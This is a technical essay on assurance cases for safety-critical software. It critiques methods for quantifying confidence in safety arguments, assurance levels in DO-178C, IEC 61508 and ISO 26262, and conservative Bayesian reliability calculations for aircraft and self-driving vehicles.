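Graydon and Holloway's most dramatic example contains an arithmetic mistake. In the case with the worthless proof, they merged 19 of the 21 hazards into one and reported that belief fell from 0.765 to 0.079. They had added up three hazards but still divided by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555 belief, 0.370 disbelief and 0.075 uncertainty. How the hazards are counted still affects the result, but the merged argument, like the original, would pass Ayoub and colleagues' test. Graydon and Holloway say it would fail.

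Bloomfield and Rushby consider the splitting example contrived, because a good argument divides naturally into parts. They add that confidence in each part would change with the division. For instance, if developers split one test campaign into ten, each would justify less confidence than the whole.

That is true of test campaigns, but splitting a claim about hazards has the opposite effect. If an assessor is 95% confident that the developers have dealt with all ten hazards, the confidence for each one must be at least 95%. A better answer is to weight the parts by their share of the risk, as Bloomfield and Rushby's rule allows. If the ten new parts together keep the half of the weight that the original claim had, the average stays at 72.5%. Graydon and Holloway accept that equal weights may be the cause, but the papers they studied give little guidance on choosing others.

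### An incomplete list of hazards

Zhao and colleagues (2012) use a standard Bayesian network to calculate confidence that a system is safe because the developers have eliminated every listed hazard. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence that the list is complete:

| Confidence that the list is complete | Confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.460% |
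| 0.1% | 86.404% |

(Bloomfield and Rushby's report gives the last input as 0.01%, but the NASA study used 0.1%.)

An assessor who was almost certain that hazards were missing would therefore still be 86% confident in the system. This is because one table in the network gives at least an 80% chance that the premises are adequate, even if the list of hazards is incomplete. The network also assumes 90% confidence that the developers have eliminated the listed hazards, so confidence in the system can never fall below 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, however bad the list is. Zhao and colleagues call the table "very arbitrary" and say that experts should discuss it in practice.

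The NASA study lists another input, the chance that engineers could obtain information about missing hazards, as 85%, which would make the last result 74.7%. The software probably used 20% instead, because that value reproduces all three published results. Both 74.7% and the published last result are far too high for a system whose hazard list nobody trusts.

The fault seems to lie in ready-made tables rather than in Bayesian networks in general. An assessor can find this kind of fault in a minute by setting an essential input close to zero and checking whether the result drops sharply.

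### Measuring the wrong thing

Some counterexamples involve poor choices of what to measure. Nair and colleagues assess a hazard log with questions such as whether a different person checked it and whether there is information about the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two independent engineers whom everyone knows to be incompetent. The answer to every question could still be "absolutely", because a record of incompetence is information about competence, so the log would get a very high rating.

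A European project called SERENE published a network that judges safety from the frequency of failures and their severity, as two separate factors. Graydon and Holloway compared two systems with the same four frequencies and the same four severities. In the good system, the most frequent failure was the least serious. In the bad system, it was the most serious. Multiplying each frequency by its severity gives a total risk of about 1 for the good system and about 1,000,000 for the bad one, but the network rates the two as equally safe. (The study prints 10 for the good system, but its own figures add up to 1.01.)

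### Checking the logic before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these failures come from using one calculation for too many purposes. In their method, assessors first deal with the defeaters and check that the argument is sound, and only then use numbers to measure its strength. A claim with 5% belief would never count as true, so assessors would not include it in an average. A failed test would be an open defeater, which the developers would have to investigate before going further.

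This deals with the extreme examples. It also fits Graydon and Holloway's own warning against relying only on a calculated figure to find problems in a safety case. But it makes the result depend on the confidence threshold at which assessors judge a claim to be true. Suppose a case has 20 subclaims about hazards, 19 at 99% confidence and one at 80%. With a threshold of 90%, the weak subclaim fails and the top claim has no support. At 75%, the weak subclaim passes and the simple average is 98%, even though the probability that the developers have dealt with all 20 hazards is still no more than 80%.

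In their reply, Bloomfield and Rushby do not say where the threshold should be. They rule out a hazard list with 0.01% confidence and calculate a result for one with 85%, which leaves most of the range between them open. For lists that pass, their rule sensibly gives less confidence in the system when there is less confidence in the list. The result is 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 76.5% when it is 85%.

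They concede that their new rules, like most others, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many, so their conclusion that the counterexamples do not affect their method is too strong. The logical check limits how weak a hidden subclaim can be, but an average can still hide any subclaim above the check's threshold. Reporting the lowest confidence next to the average would be a simple precaution. In the example with the worthless proof, a reader would then see 0.05 as well as 0.765.

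### Newer proposals

Researchers have continued to propose new calculations. *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) develops another using Bayesian networks. Diemert and colleagues report that Idmessaoud and colleagues have turned to possibilistic logic, which reasons about what is possible and what is necessary. Idmessaoud's group wanted to avoid the exaggerated changes in confidence that come from multiplying many fractions together.

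Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, avoid numbers altogether. They grade every claim as true, false or uncertain, and allow "true" or "false" on the basis of evidence only if the knowledge behind it is strong. That requires four things:

- The evidence points consistently in one direction, and people have looked for evidence against it.
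- Its interpretation is uncontroversial.
- The source is trustworthy, or an independent party has checked the evidence.
- The method is a recognised one that people applied correctly, or independent experts have approved it.

If the knowledge is weaker, the assessor can still treat the claim as an assumption, as long as someone can enforce it or would notice and respond if it stopped being true.

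Their example is a program that looks for cracks in photographs. The top claim is that it finds cracks as well as an expert who inspects the object up close. Tests show it does as well as experts who look at the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks in person than in photographs. Nobody has settled that objection, so the top claim is uncertain.

With this method, strong evidence about 20 hazards cannot hide weak evidence about another, but the verdict is the same for one small doubt as for 20 large ones. Hafver and colleagues tolerate this because they think nobody should accept an argument with remaining uncertainties. As with Bloomfield and Rushby's check, the verdict depends heavily on where the assessor sets the threshold, in this case between strong and weak knowledge.

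Their rule for combining claims also has a flaw. It makes a claim false if its subclaims are false and the step from them to the claim is justified. False subclaims do not usually show that a claim is false, since a man who was not born in Bermuda can still be a British citizen. "Uncertain" would be the safer result unless the claim also implies its subclaims.

Hafver and colleagues mention a numerical version of the rule, in which a 50% probability stands for complete ignorance, but advise against it because the number would look more precise than the knowledge allows. This version would also make Ann's 50% and Ben's 50% look the same again.

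### What would count as a test

Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests for any method of this kind. It should give similar results when different people apply it to the same argument, and when it is applied to different acceptable arguments for the same system. Systems with higher calculated confidence should also have fewer accidents. This last test is the most important but also the hardest to carry out, because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

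Proponents have mostly offered weaker evidence. Nair and colleagues presented their method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral, but none had data on its accuracy. Hafver and colleagues say they have not yet tested their method on real cases. *Certus* gives a worked example from the car industry.

Diemert and Weber estimate that grading confidence in an argument with about 350 nodes would take 13 hours with Certus, 14 with a Bayesian network and 26 with a Dempster-Shafer method. They describe these times as rough illustrations, because they relied on intuition to choose five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a reasoning step. They developed Certus, and Diemert works for a company that sells assurance-case tools.

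Those choices determine most of the result. The argument has 132 items of evidence, which take 11 hours to assess at five minutes each with either Certus or the Bayesian network. The Dempster-Shafer method needs two judgements per item, a decision and a confidence in it, so the evidence takes 22 hours. If an assessor can make both judgements in the same five minutes, its total falls from 26 hours to about 15. Timing a few assessors would show whether recording ignorance takes that much longer.

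## Asking for less assurance where the risk is lower

Assurance is expensive, so most standards require less of it where a failure would do less harm. The software that moves an aircraft's control surfaces, for example, needs much stronger evidence than the software that records faults for the maintenance crew. Rushby calls this practice graduated assurance. Assessors therefore regularly have to approve cases that are weaker on purpose.

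### How standards assign levels

Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes the usual procedure for setting assurance levels. Engineers assess the risks of the whole system, write safety requirements that reduce those risks, and assign a level to each requirement or component. They then develop and check the software with the rigour required at that level.

In civil aviation, the level depends on how bad the effects of a failure could be. According to LDRA's *DO 178C Technical Briefing v2.1*, engineers analyse the hazards before development begins, then allocate the resulting levels to the subsystems. DO-178C sets these requirements for software:

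| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a large loss of safety | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor: for example, a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 5 |

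Level E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety, has no objectives. Independence means that the person who checks an item is not the person who produced it. (Some published counts of the objectives that need independence are three lower at every level.)

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Developers define safety functions, such as stopping a press when somebody opens its guard, and give each function a SIL. SIL 4, the highest, corresponds to between one dangerous failure in 100 million operating hours and one in a billion, and each level down allows ten times as many. The SIL also determines which techniques the standard recommends. If developers don't use a "highly recommended" technique, they must justify that decision to the assessors.

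ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the strictest, the reverse of DO-178C. For each hazard, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur (exposure), and how easily the driver could prevent it (controllability). They make these judgements as if the component had no safety mechanisms of its own. Brakes that fail at motorway speed would rate badly on all three, but a rear wiper that stops would not.

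All three schemes rely on the hazard analysis. If engineers underestimate a hazard, as the Nimrod's project team did when it rated the fire risk "Tolerable", the standard will require too little evidence, and the developers can still comply with it fully.

### The problem with removing parts of an argument

The UK Ministry of Defence expects a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Rushby (2016) points out in *Assurance Cases and their Evidence Arguments* that if a Level A case fits this description, a Level D case with 45 fewer objectives must fit it less well, or not at all.

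The difficulty is greater for anyone who wants every case to be sound. Either the Level A argument needs all its parts, which means the Level D argument has gaps, or developers at Level A seem to be working on 45 objectives they could do without.

Bloomfield and Rushby insist on sound arguments even for items that pose less risk, and would save money only by reducing some of the thresholds for evidence and rigour. Whether a standard keeps the argument sound depends on how it weakens the case. Rushby distinguishes three ways of doing so: dropping subclaims, lowering the thresholds for evidence, and restructuring the argument.

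### Dropping subclaims

Developers could leave out a subclaim, or keep it and offer only token evidence, which has the same effect. Rushby advises against this because it can invalidate a step in the argument. In the unreachable-code case, for example, the step to the top claim fails without the static analysis. If a step still holds without a subclaim, he says, the subclaim was redundant and the developers should have simplified the original argument.

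This overlooks a good reason for redundancy. *Combining Software Evidence*, by Weaver, Despotou and colleagues, distinguishes linked support, where a claim needs all its subclaims, from convergent support, where each subclaim supports the whole claim on its own. A second convergent subclaim is logically unnecessary but can make people more confident, so developers could reasonably include it at Level A and leave it out at Level D.

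Finding out which kind of subclaim DO-178C removes requires reconstructing its argument, which Holloway and Graydon (2018) did for all four levels in *Explicate ’78*. They used DO-178C's own wording wherever they could, speculated as little as possible, and finished the reconstruction before judging the argument. Staff at the US Federal Aviation Administration commented on drafts.

Their reconstruction shows what happens to the seven objectives for reviewing high-level requirements:

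| Objective for the high-level requirements | Level D | Level C | Level B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with the system requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes, with independence |
| Are accurate and consistent | Yes | Yes | Yes, with independence |
| Are traceable to the system requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are verifiable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conform to standards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contain accurate algorithms | No | Yes | Yes, with independence |
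| Are compatible with the target computer | No | No | Yes |

Level D still requires compliance and traceability, the two subclaims that the argument needs. It drops verifiability, which the argument doesn't use as a premise. It also drops the objective about algorithms, but that objective largely duplicates the compliance one, because an inaccurate algorithm would normally break compliance too. The Level D argument therefore seems as sound as those for the other levels in this part of DO-178C.

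That is harder to say for the document as a whole, because it rarely explains why a set of objectives is enough. Holloway and Graydon looked for the reasoning behind the three Level D objectives in the table and found none. They could write only that showing these things "is sufficient for Level D software", which gives a reviewer no reasoning to check.

Their top claim also changes with the level. At Level D, the claim is that the software performs its intended function at an "acceptable level of safety for Level D". This removes the contradiction between the levels, since each has its own claim to support. But the wording leaves unspecified how much safety is acceptable at Level D, which is the difficult question.

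### Lowering the thresholds

Developers can also keep every subclaim and accept weaker evidence for some of them. The argument remains sound but loses strength, as in the earlier example of test coverage. DO-178C sets these coverage requirements, shown here for an instruction that runs "if A and B":

| Level | What the tests must achieve | Fewest tests |
|---|---|---|
| D | No requirement for code coverage | – |
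| C | Every statement runs (statement coverage) | 1 |
| B | Every decision also comes out both true and false (decision coverage) | 2 |
| A | Each condition is also shown to affect the decision by itself (MC/DC) | 3 |

Suppose the programmer wrote "or" instead of "and". The single test at Level C makes A and B both true, and the faulty program passes. At Level B, the second test might make both false, and the program would pass again. At Level A, one of the tests has to make A true and B false. The instruction then runs when it should not, which exposes the mistake.

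Level A adds only two objectives to Level B: MC/DC and a check on any executable code that engineers cannot trace to the source code, such as code that the compiler added. Level A also requires independence for 12 more objectives than Level B does. Holloway and Graydon classify all these differences as matters of confidence, which fits the idea of keeping the argument and changing only its strength.

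Rushby notes that developers may want to keep some evidence at full strength because a weaker version would be hard to justify. A good candidate is the record of which release the engineers tested, since test results from the wrong release are useless at any assurance level. DO-178C seems to follow this principle, since all its objectives for configuration management (tracking versions and changes) apply at every level, although some cover fewer documents at lower levels.

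### Removing the low-level requirements

The largest reduction, 36 objectives, is from Level C to Level D. Many of these objectives concern the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. For example, a high-level requirement might be to sound an alarm when cabin pressure falls below a limit. The low-level requirements might add that the program uses the middle reading from three sensors and ignores any reading more than a second old.

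Rushby, drawing on an early version of Holloway's reconstruction, sees this reduction as restructuring the argument. At Level C, the argument goes from the high-level requirements to the low-level ones and then to the code. Level D replaces these two steps with one. The shorter argument can still be sound, so he regards this as a valid way to weaken a case.

The final reconstruction makes this less clear. Holloway and Graydon first put the low-level requirements in the main argument for Level C, but later moved them to a separate confidence argument. Several DO-178C experts agreed with the change. The change makes sense because developers at Level C must also show directly that the code satisfies the high-level requirements, under the same objectives as at Level D. The low-level requirements therefore give additional support for the same conclusion. On this view, Level D keeps the basic structure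 of the argument but loses some of its support.

The second route can catch mistakes that the direct one misses. In the alarm example, a tester could simulate low pressure and hear the alarm. The test would not reveal that the program relied on an old reading unless the tester also thought to supply one. A reviewer who compared the code with the low-level requirement would have a good chance of noticing the mistake.

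Rushby made a similar point in 2016. He thought an argument that goes through the low-level requirements is more credible than one that gets to the code "in a single leap", and that adding up the strength of the evidence does not capture this difference. He suggested that a better measure might include how well the argument withstands defeaters, but left the idea for future work.

### A lower threshold or a weaker claim?

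An obvious objection to lowering thresholds is that it is no different from offering strong evidence for a weaker claim. Suppose that 98% test coverage makes an assessor 90% confident that a program contains no unreachable code. The developers could present this in two ways:

- They claim that the program contains no unreachable code, and the assessor accepts 90% confidence. The steps above this claim can stay deductive.
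- They claim only that the tests exercised 98% of the code, which is almost certain. This does not imply what the next step needs, so that step becomes inductive.

The evidence and the doubt are the same in both versions, but Rushby accepts only the first. His reason, which he calls pragmatic, is that reviewers have a rigorous procedure for checking deductive steps but not inductive ones. This convinces me that the doubt should go next to the evidence, where assessors will look for it, but the assessor then has to report the lower threshold.

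As a third option, developers can sometimes weaken every claim, including the top one. For a machine that poses little risk, they could claim one dangerous failure in a million hours instead of one in 100 million. The reasoning can still be deductive and the evidence strong. This suits IEC 61508, where each safety integrity level (SIL) has a range of failure rates. It is less suitable for DO-178C, where the argument is mainly about whether the software is correct, because correctness is not a matter of degree.

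### Should developers weaken a case evenly?

Rushby suggests lowering the threshold a little for every subclaim instead of a lot for a few. He supports this with the two older rules for combining confidence, the sum of doubts and the product. In his example, a top claim rests on ten subclaims that each have 99% confidence. The last row of this table is an addition to his figures:

| Confidence in the ten subclaims | Total doubt | Top claim, sum of doubts | Top claim, product |
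|---|---|---|---|
| All at 99% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| One at 50%, nine at 99% | 59% | 41% | 46% |
| All at 95% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| All at 94.1% | 59% | 41% | 54% |

Weakening evenly, as in the third row, looks better than weakening unevenly, as in the second, but the comparison is unfair because the third row has less total doubt. The last row spreads the full 59% of doubt evenly. The sum of doubts then gives 41% again, so evenness makes no difference by that method. The product is still higher for even weakening, at 54% against 46%.

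Rushby also takes the example to show that the weakest link dominates the result. This is true when one subclaim is far weaker than the rest, but not always. A case with nine certain subclaims and one at 90% gets 90% under both rules. A case with ten subclaims at 95% gets a much lower result, even though its weakest link is stronger.

The newer rules from Bloomfield and Rushby lead to different conclusions. A simple average of the ten subclaims is 94.1% however the developers distribute the 59% of doubt. When two independent methods support the same claim, it is better to weaken them unevenly. If both start at 99% confidence and one drops to 50%, multiplying their doubts still gives 99.5% confidence in the claim. If the developers spread the same total doubt evenly, confidence is 74.5% in each method and 93.5% in the claim.

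These comparisons leave out money, although saving money is the reason for weakening the case. Suppose that for any subclaim, each tenfold reduction in doubt costs $100,000. Letting confidence in one subclaim fall from 99% to 50% then saves about $170,000. The developers could save the same amount by spending $17,000 less on each of the ten subclaims, which would raise the doubt in each from 1% to only about 1.5%. Summing the doubts would then give 85% confidence in the top claim, compared with 41% if they made the whole saving on one subclaim.

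This is a much better argument for spreading the weakening evenly than the original figures. It assumes diminishing returns, which seem likely because the first few tests of a program usually reveal more than the last few. It also implies that if doubt about one subclaim is unusually expensive to remove, the developers should leave more doubt there and less elsewhere.

Rushby mentions the further objection that some subclaims matter more than others. A mistake about a fire hazard could destroy an aircraft, while a mistake about a flickering display might only annoy the crew. DO-178C does not relax its objectives evenly. It drops everything about low-level requirements between Levels C and D, but keeps the same objectives for dealing with the certification authority from Level A to Level D.

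### Whether the levels work

Standards and guides often list failure rates next to the levels. Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, pairs Level A with at most one failure in a billion (by convention, per hour of flight), Level B with one in 10 million, and both C and D with about one in 100,000. These figures are limits on how often a failure may occur, given the harm it could do, not measurements of how often software at each level fails.

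Engineers could not feasibly measure the failure rate for Level A before an aircraft enters service. To be 95% confident of fewer than one failure in a billion hours, they would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340,000 years of continuous operation for one aircraft. A rate of one failure in 100,000 hours is far easier to check, because a hundred aircraft each flying ten hours a day would accumulate the necessary 300,000 hours in 300 days.

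The best evidence for DO-178C is the excellent safety record of airliners, which suggests that the requirements for the most critical software are strict enough. The record does not show whether they are stricter than necessary, and it shows very little about Level D. Failures of Level D software should have only minor effects, so they could be frequent without ever causing a serious incident. Rushby also admits that "We don't really know why DO-178B worked", referring to the previous edition. Without knowing which objectives were responsible for the good record, nobody can be sure which ones a lower level can safely omit.

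A better test would compare how often software at each level fails in service, counting minor failures as well as serious ones. Companies tend to keep such data confidential.

Graydon accepts that people can work with levels, since they have done so for decades, but finds little evidence to support some of the ways they use them. For example, IEC 61508 lets developers combine two independent versions of a function at one SIL and claim the next SIL up. Graydon knows of no evidence that this is valid in every case where people apply it.

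The rule allows a much smaller claim than full independence would justify. If each version fails on one in 1,000 demands and their failures are fully independent, both will fail together on only one in a million. Moving up one SIL requires only a tenfold improvement, to one in 10,000. The pair achieves that as long as the second version fails on no more than a tenth of the demands on which the first fails. Two programs written from the same faulty specification could easily violate that condition, and might fail on all the same demands.

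Assessors may also disagree about whether developers have met the requirements of a level. Graydon mentions anecdotes about companies that shop around for lenient assessors. Vague standards make this easier. For checking a software design, ISO 26262 "highly recommends" control flow analysis and data flow analysis but only "recommends" formal verification, although Graydon considers the first two formal analyses as well. He thinks developers and assessors could understandably read such advice differently.

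Levels can also cause confusion because they can describe the confidence that a system needs, that one of its components needs, or that the evidence provides. A supplier may call a component "SIL 3" because its evidence satisfied an assessor for one particular machine. Anyone who wants to use it in a different machine still has to find out whether that evidence covers the new conditions. If the new machine comes under a different standard, even basic terms such as "fault" may mean something different.

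Weaver and colleagues propose giving levels to the claims in the argument instead. Developers choose a level for the top claim and work out what level each subclaim needs to support it. Once they have the evidence, they check from the bottom up whether every claim has reached its level. This would let an assessor see where a case is weaker. But it also needs rules for combining levels. In Weaver's earlier work, for example, two sufficiently different subclaims at level 3 can support a claim at level 4. Graydon notes that Weaver offers no evidence for these rules either.

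## From confidence in the case to a decision about the system

A confidence figure describes an argument, but the people who receive it have to make a decision about the system. For example, an assessor may be 99% confident that an aircraft program is correct, while the regulator wants to know how likely the program is to fail with people on board.

### The chance of a life without failures

Rushby works this out for a case whose top claim is that the software is correct, meaning that it meets the system requirements. A demand is an occasion when the software has to work, such as a flight. Let p be the probability that the software has no faults, and q the probability that it fails on a random demand if it does have faults.

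Software without faults survives any number of demands. Faulty software survives one demand with probability 1 − q, and n independent demands with probability (1 − q)^n. Overall:

chance of surviving n demands = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

Suppose p is 99%, q is one in a million, and the aircraft will make a million flights. The probability that faulty software would complete them all without failing is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 0.368. The overall chance of no failure is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.368 ≈ 0.994.

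Over ten million flights, faulty software would almost certainly fail, yet the overall chance of no failure drops only to 99.0%. It never falls below p, however long the fleet flies. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show why this lower bound is useful, using the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands. To be 90% sure of no accident, the developers could show that the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Alternatively, they could show with 90% confidence that it has no dangerous faults, and the 90% figure would then hold for any number of demands.

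The floor exists only if the claim is that there are no faults. A claim of "fewer than one failure in a million demands" can be true of a system that is almost certain to fail at some point in a long life. For a whole system, Rushby also multiplies p by the probability that random events stay within what the case assumes, for example that no more than three accelerometers fail. If that probability is 99.9%, the floor is 98.9%. The floor also falls over time, because more flights give more chances for a fourth accelerometer to fail.

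High confidence that a program has no catastrophic faults is not enough to protect passengers either. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine 90% confidence that a program has no such faults, but a 1% failure rate per flight if it has them. The chance of a catastrophe within the first 500 flights would then be nearly 10%. The regulator therefore also needs some evidence about q, the failure rate if the program is faulty.

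### What failure-free experience adds

That evidence can come from tests or earlier operation. After r demands without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives the chance of surviving n more:

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(r + n)] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^r]

Nobody knows q. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can estimate it, because people judge probabilities well only when they get regular feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that for any p, r and n, some value of q gives the lowest possible answer, so the assessor does not need to estimate q.

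Suppose p is 90%, with 1,000 failure-free demands in the past and 1,000 to come. If q were one in 100, the software would almost certainly have failed already. If q were one in a million, it would probably survive the next 1,000 demands too. The chance of a failure in those demands is highest, at 2.6%, when q is between these values, at about seven in 10,000. The assessor can therefore report at least 97.4% confidence that the software will survive them, without knowing q. In this approach, called conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend and assumes the worst about everything else.

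The worst assumption depends on the question, so it is easy to be optimistic by accident. An assessor who assumed a q of one in 100, which sounds pessimistic, would be nearly certain after 1,000 successes that the software was perfect.

When the numbers of demands are large, only the ratio of past to future demands matters. These are the worst-case chances of surviving the future demands:

| Failure-free past demands, compared with future demands | p = 50% | p = 90% | p = 99% |
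|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| One hundredth as many | 51.6% | 90.5% | 99.05% |
| One tenth as many | 59.6% | 92.7% | 99.28% |
| Equally many | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.75% |
| Ten times as many | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.96% |

Rushby says that for p above 90%, the result is "well above" the floor once past experience exceeds a tenth of the future demands. This slightly overstates the benefit, since experience on that scale removes only about a quarter of the doubt, while experience equal to the future demands removes about three quarters. An assessor should not treat one tenth as a target, because it is roughly where experience starts to make a difference.

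### Growing a fleet in stages

An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more, but its developers might manage only 1,000 test flights. Rushby argues that certifiers initially need confidence only in perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in the type's whole life. If nothing fails, that experience supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

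If each stage has ten times as many flights as all the experience before it, five stages take the total from 1,000 flights to about 160 million. With p at 90%, the worst-case confidence at the start of each stage is 92.7%. Because the software either has faults or it doesn't, the risks do not add up across the stages, and the chance of a failure anywhere in the five stages is still at most 10%.

Rushby calls this the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in commercial aviation. The explanation fits what regulators do, but that is weak evidence that it explains their success, because factories would deliver aircraft gradually anyway.

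*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies the same reasoning to self-driving vehicles. It calculates a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation for which confidence stays high enough. If p is 92% and the regulator wants 95% confidence of no mishaps, the horizon is five times the past operation. Suppose five pilot vehicles run for two years, or 120 vehicle-months. This supports another 600 vehicle-months, enough for those five vehicles to run for ten years. If the factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use up the 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the horizon above 15 months.

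The calculation assumes that neither the vehicles nor their use will change. Experience from summer driving, for example, is poor evidence about winter. A single mishap also destroys all the confidence, because it proves that there is a fault. Bishop and colleagues therefore think the method suits simple vehicles in places such as mines, where a lifetime without mishaps is a realistic aim. Self-driving cars on public roads rely on machine learning and get frequent updates, so the method covers only their early operation.

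### Later work and its critics

Strong prior confidence can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as the average American driver. According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), conservative Bayesian inference can reduce this to 69 million if the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than the target. That is a strong assumption to make before the test. The reduction also depends on having no fatalities during testing. In an example with 43 fatalities, the conservative method needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods.

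Other researchers have relaxed the method's assumptions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, account for the assessor's doubts about whether tests are independent. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) covers a vehicle that moves to an easier environment. In its example, 200 failure-free scenarios in the new environment give 84.4% confidence. Another 1,000 from the old environment raise this to 89.9%, but further evidence from the old environment adds little.

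Operational records can also lack the detail needed for a safe conclusion. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a safety monitor that makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, two of them needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" omits that difference. They find that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such data even when trying to use it cautiously. Identifying mistakes is also hard, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that the vehicle needed to brake.

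Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that software does not fail randomly and that engineers cannot predict its failures with the statistics they use for hardware. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their counterexamples do not meet the conditions for the statistical model they criticise, which treats software executions as independent trials with a constant chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini, in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, also dispute their argument.

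Using probabilities is justified even if a program always responds to the same input in the same way, because nobody knows which inputs will arrive or which of them will trigger a fault. A better reason for scepticism is that future inputs may differ from past ones, which no amount of past success can rule out.

### Counting the risk that the case is wrong

Many top claims allow some failures, so the decision-maker has to combine the risk if the case is right with the risk if it is wrong:

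R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

Here P(ok) is the confidence in the case. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in a case that claims one accident in a million missions, and thinks that the risk could be one in 100 if the case is wrong. The total is

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

This is about five in 10,000, or 500 times the claimed risk. Nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument, so a more impressive claim would make no difference:

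| Change | Total risk per 10,000 missions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 |
| The case claims one in 10 million | 5.0 |
| Confidence in the case rises to 99% | 1.0 |
| The risk if the case is wrong is only one in 10,000 | 0.06 |

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give an example closer to aviation. With 99% confidence in a claim that the risk is one in a billion, and a risk of one in 1,000 if the claim is wrong, the total risk is about one in 100,000. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where costly assessments were badly wrong. They want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims failed, and by how much; without such data, R(not ok) is largely a guess.

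The last row of the table shows the value of what Strigini (2025) calls backup claims. A safety analysis often contains facts that would support a weaker claim even if the main one failed. A mechanical interlock, for instance, might prevent most accidents whatever the software does. The backup must not rest on the same assumption as the main claim.

The total is an average over the assessor's uncertainty, and the real accident rate may be far from it. At 1,000 missions a day, the system would have about one accident every three years if the case is right, and up to ten a day if it is wrong. Decision-makers should see both figures as well as the average.

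### Choosing a verdict

Suppose the regulator in this example tolerates a risk of one in 10,000 per mission. The claimed risk is 100 times lower than that, but the total risk is five times higher. The regulator has four options:

- **Accept.** This would be reasonable only if the total risk, including the doubt about the case, were below the limit.
- **Accept with conditions or limits.** If a pilot on board could prevent nine accidents in ten, the total risk would fall to about five in 100,000. Limiting the system to 100 missions would not reduce the risk of each one, and would still leave about a 3% chance of an accident. Such a limit makes more sense where a failure would do little harm, for example on flights without passengers.
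- **Ask for more evidence.** The developers could raise confidence in the case to just over 99%, or run test missions with nobody at risk. Bishop and colleagues use a worst-case calculation to update the total after safe operation. By the same kind of calculation, about 200 failure-free test missions would bring the risk just below one in 10,000, provided the tests resemble real missions.
- **Reject.** This is right if neither conditions nor affordable evidence could reduce the risk enough. It is also right if a reasoning step fails and the developers cannot repair it, because there is then no sound case to be confident in.

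A system may be safe even if its assurance case is rejected. Asking for more evidence makes sense only if some possible result would change the decision. If the regulator accepts the system on a condition, such as that the pilot can still take over, someone needs to be responsible for checking that the condition is met. If nobody checks, the regulator has in effect accepted the system without the condition.

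Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the assessor record the judgement in a "sentencing statement". In an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the assessor states that they understand the system and how critical the decision is, can follow the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, and have looked for doubts and for evidence that could disprove the claim. QinetiQ's staff, who signed off the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports, could not honestly have signed such a statement.

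### Showing confidence to executives

The final decision-maker may be an executive with little technical training and little time. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues recommend a diagram with a short written explanation. The diagram should show at least the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, how far independent experts agree, and the calculated confidence. In their example the calculated confidence is low, which they expect would prompt the executive to ask questions.

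The explanation should define the terms in the top claim. For example, "unacceptable risk" could be defined as a probability above a stated threshold of losing a stated sum of money or number of lives. A one-page summary of the case can also help if it accurately reflects the full argument.

They also advise stating risks negatively, as "a 10% chance of harm" instead of "a 90% chance of no harm". Patients are more likely to accept a drug when they hear the positive version, so positive wording may encourage risk-taking. But negative wording could make an executive too cautious, so giving both versions would be fairer.

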